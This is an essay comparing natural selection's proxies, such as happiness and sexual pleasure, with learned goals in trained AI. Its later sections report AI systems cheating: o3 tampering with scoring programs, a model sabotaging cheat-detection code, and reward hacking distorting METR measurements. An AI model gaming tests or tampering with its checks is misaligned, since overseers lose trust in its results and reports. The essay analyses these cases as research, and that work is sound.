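Happiness may work similarly. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) treats it as an instrument for comparing options, and assumes that the brain can produce only a limited range of happiness and can't detect very small differences in it. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and a gatherer notices only differences of 0.05 or more. One tree yields 10 fruits on average and another yields 11, each with a standard deviation of 2. If happiness rose evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 fruits, the trees would differ by only 0.01 in average happiness,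 and she couldn't tell which was better. If her happiness is instead 1 above 10.5 fruits and 0 below, the better tree makes her happy 60% of the time and the other 40%, a difference she can easily notice.

In a rich year the trees yield 20 and 21. With the old reference point, both would make her happy almost every time, and she would again be unable to choose between them. So selection favours a reference point that moves, here to 20.5. She then picks the better tree and is happy 60% of the time, as before, with almost twice the fruit. The moving reference point helps her find fruit, but it also keeps more fruit from bringing lasting happiness.

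These models show what selection could have favoured under stated assumptions, but they don't show that it happened. Rayo and Becker add that their approach is relevant only to the extent that we still have our ancestors' adaptations. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's accounts ignore relevant distinctions from other evolutionary research, and that taking those distinctions seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

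### The robot and the sleeper

In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. She will sleep until 2401 in a capsule that needs power and protection. She could install it in a fixed place with sun and water, but then it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a road there. So she builds a robot to carry it. Because she will be asleep, the robot has to find energy, make its own plans, and compete or form alliances with other robots with similar missions. It may start long projects that do her no good, or another robot may persuade it to give up its mission.

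Some philosophers held that the robot's apparent thoughts would have only a meaning borrowed from its designer's purposes. Dennett replied that the same would then be true of people, since selection built them as "survival machines" for their genes, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the comparison as too radical, even though the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

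Stanovich (2004), in *The Robot's Rebellion*, calls genes replicators, because they pass on their structure by copying, and bodies vehicles, because they deal with the environment on the genes' behalf. He says that people exist to help genes reproduce, though people often assume the reverse. A descendant five generations on shares only a thirty-second of a person's genes, so reproduction doesn't preserve the person. He argues that people, alone among vehicles, can understand their situation and define their own goals, which he calls the robot's rebellion.

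Dennett's story makes the rebellion look worse than it is. The sleeper is a person who would die if her robot abandoned her, and most of us would feel the robot had wronged her. Genes can't suffer or be disappointed. Saying that genes have interests is shorthand for saying that some of them become more common, and nobody owes them anything for that.

### The reflection is inherited too

People would have to use reason to overrule their genes' interests, but selection produced reason too. If reason spread because it helped our ancestors leave more descendants, one might suspect that it still serves the genes even when it appears to oppose them.

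An ability's origin doesn't determine what someone can use it for. Selection favours an ability for its average effect, but particular uses can have the opposite effect. In Bear and Rand's model, for example, a tendency to deliberate spreads if it gains enough over many encounters. Dennett's robot needed the power to form its own plans to protect the sleeper, but that power also let it drift away from her purposes. Over and Evans (2001) report in *Rational distinctions and adaptations* that Stanovich and his colleague Richard West think deliberate reasoning mainly concerns normative rationality, or how people ought to think, rather than evolutionary rationality.

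The objection is harder to answer when it concerns wants instead of reasoning. A person who rebels in the name of friendship, comfort or knowledge got those values from inherited likings, upbringing and culture, which are also products of outer optimizers. So the rebellion can't free anybody from inheritance altogether. At most, a person can use some inherited parts to check others, much as people find errors in arithmetic by doing more arithmetic, and can reject a want that conflicts with most of what she cares about. This is less than the word "rebellion" suggests, but it is enough to distinguish her goals from the spread of her genes.

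In *Adaptationism*, Cosmides and Tooby (2021) attack the standard that the rebels appeal to. They accept that the methods of mathematicians, economists and philosophers are useful for problems our ancestors never faced, such as producing scientific knowledge. But they say that nothing justifies using those methods to measure human rationality, and that the goals behind them are the wrong ones from an evolutionary perspective.

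This is a fair warning to psychologists explaining how the mind works, because a mechanism may look like a blunder only when judged by a task it didn't evolve to do. It is much less relevant to someone deciding what to do today. If she is choosing a pension, it doesn't help her that her intuitions suited a different problem. And if modern goals have no special authority, it isn't clear why ancestral ones should.

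### Contraception and the failure of proxies

Selection made sex pleasurable, and for our ancestors pleasure and procreation usually went together. Contraception separates them. Prospect's *What drives the human*, a review of Stanovich's book, gives this as an example of people pursuing their own goal of pleasure while frustrating the genes' goal of reproduction.

People may also limit their families to give each child more, but evidence from Sweden counts against the idea that this leads to more descendants in the long run. In a 2012 study by Anna Goodman and two colleagues of people born there in the early twentieth century and their descendants, children from small families did better at school and earned more, but small families didn't lead to more descendants later. Rayo and Robson also cite the general fall in fertility as incomes rose. By their own standards, these parents mostly chose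 well, with the help of a technology that took a great deal of deliberation to invent.

The pleasure of sex is a proxy, a quantity that an agent pursues because it usually goes with what the outer optimizer selects for. Proxies also cause trouble in schools and companies, where a measure stops working once people aim at it. Economists call a version of this Goodhart's law. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call it proxy failure and argue that it is an inherent risk in any system that pursues goals. They give the example of standardized tests, which lead teachers to teach to the test.

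Suppose a teacher has ten hours. An hour on the subject adds one point to both her pupils' understanding and their test score, while an hour on exam technique adds three points to the score and nothing to understanding. As long as nobody cares about scores, she spends all ten hours on the subject, and both understanding and the score reach 10. When her pay depends on scores, she spends all ten on technique instead, and the score rises to 30 while understanding falls to 0, so the score no longer measures understanding.

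Contraception fits this pattern only partly. The link between sex and children broke because people who already wanted sex gained a new option. Nobody had rewarded their ancestors for finding ways to get the pleasure without the children, and selection doesn't deliberately change the measure in response, as a manager might. Selection continues, though, and it should now favour any inherited tendency to want children directly, which made little difference when sex led to them anyway. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui and colleagues, lists proxy failure among the general ways rationality breaks down, because a faster process can drift from the aims of the slower one that set it up.

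### Trained networks with objectives of their own

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues raised the same possibility for machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. When training, itself an optimizer, produces a network that does this, they call the network a mesa-optimizer. The network's objective can differ from the one used in training, as long as it leads to good enough results on the cases that training covers.

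People disagree about whether ordinary training produces such networks, and one forum post is titled *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. But a network can pursue the wrong thing without containing a search. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent they had trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran past the coin to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent's abilities carry over to new situations, but the goal it seemed to have does not.

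"Get the coin" and "go right" earned identical rewards throughout training, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of training levels made the error much rarer.

Recent evidence about language models mostly concerns cheating on tests. In 2025 METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sometimes tampered with the programs that timed or scored its work. When asked, the model answered that this wasn't what the user wanted. Later that year Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat on programming exercises during training and also behaved worse elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When the training instructions allowed cheating in those exercises, the model still cheated, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared.

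Cheating can now greatly distort measurements of what a model can do. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR found that the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol could be anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The gap shows that this model could pass tests without doing the tasks, but it doesn't show what the model was aiming at. A model might cheat because it has a lasting aim of getting high scores, because training strengthened particular tricks, or because the instructions were vague about what it was allowed to do.

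### Is evolution a good guide to training?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on the comparison between evolution and machine learning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection, the only process known to have produced minds like ours, optimized our ancestors over an immense time for a single thing, passing on their genes. Yet humans like sweetness, invent calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception, and those who learn what selection optimized for mostly don't care.

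On this view the cause is general. Training adjusts a network according to its behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. Those goals lead to different behaviour when the system gains new options, and a more capable system can create more options for itself. So good behaviour while a system is weak is little evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

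Critics such as Quintin Pope think evolution is the wrong comparison for training. Selection acts on genomes, which specify a brain only roughly, and the brain then learns most of what it values during life. Gradient descent adjusts a network's connections directly. Training is therefore closer to a person's own learning, and people do often come to value what others consistently reward and teach. Unlike selection, which can't look ahead, designers can also test a system, add rare cases that separate two possible goals to its training data, and train it again.

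The economic models also support the critics. The agent in Samuelson and Swinkels's model needs a want for food because it misjudges the danger of going hungry, and the parent in Robson's needs one because she has too few children to learn from. A language model, by contrast, learns from text what people want before anyone trains it to be helpful, and a designer can score millions of its answers. If wants for means such as food arise to make up for missing knowledge, a well-informed network has less need of them.

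However, in the same models, the agent that knows q but already wants food still eats every time. Knowledge makes the want unnecessary but doesn't remove it. Similarly, a network could keep a crude tendency it picked up early in training even after learning better, unless training continues to penalize the tendency in cases where it matters.

Contraception proves that a powerful optimizer can produce an intelligent agent with goals other than the one it was optimized for. It is weak evidence about how often training will do so, because that depends on how much the learner knew, how detailed the feedback was and whether training covered the cases in which the goals differ. Natural selection and gradient descent differ in all three.

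The comparison also leaves out an earlier gap in machine learning, between what designers intend and what they score. Evolution has no intentions, so its only gap is between what selection favors and what people want. A model that cheats to pass a test may be pursuing the score too faithfully, whereas people who use contraception depart from what selection favors. Better scoring would correct that model, but it wouldn't be enough for one that had learned to pursue a different goal and passed the tests anyway.
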